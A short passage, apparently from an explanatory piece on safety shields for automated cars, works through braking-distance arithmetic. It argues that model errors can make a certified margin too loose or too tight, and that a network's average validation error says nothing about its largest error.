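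Model errors can change the result in either direction. If the car's brakes can achieve 6 m/s², it stops in 8.3 metres, and the shield's true surplus is about 3.7 metres, more than the certified maximum of 2.5. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres, so the shield's 12 metres are too few and making it more permissive would increase the danger. The same applies to Ye and colleagues' sets, which are valid for the neural network model. The researchers report the network's average squared error on validation data, but this doesn't bound its largest error.
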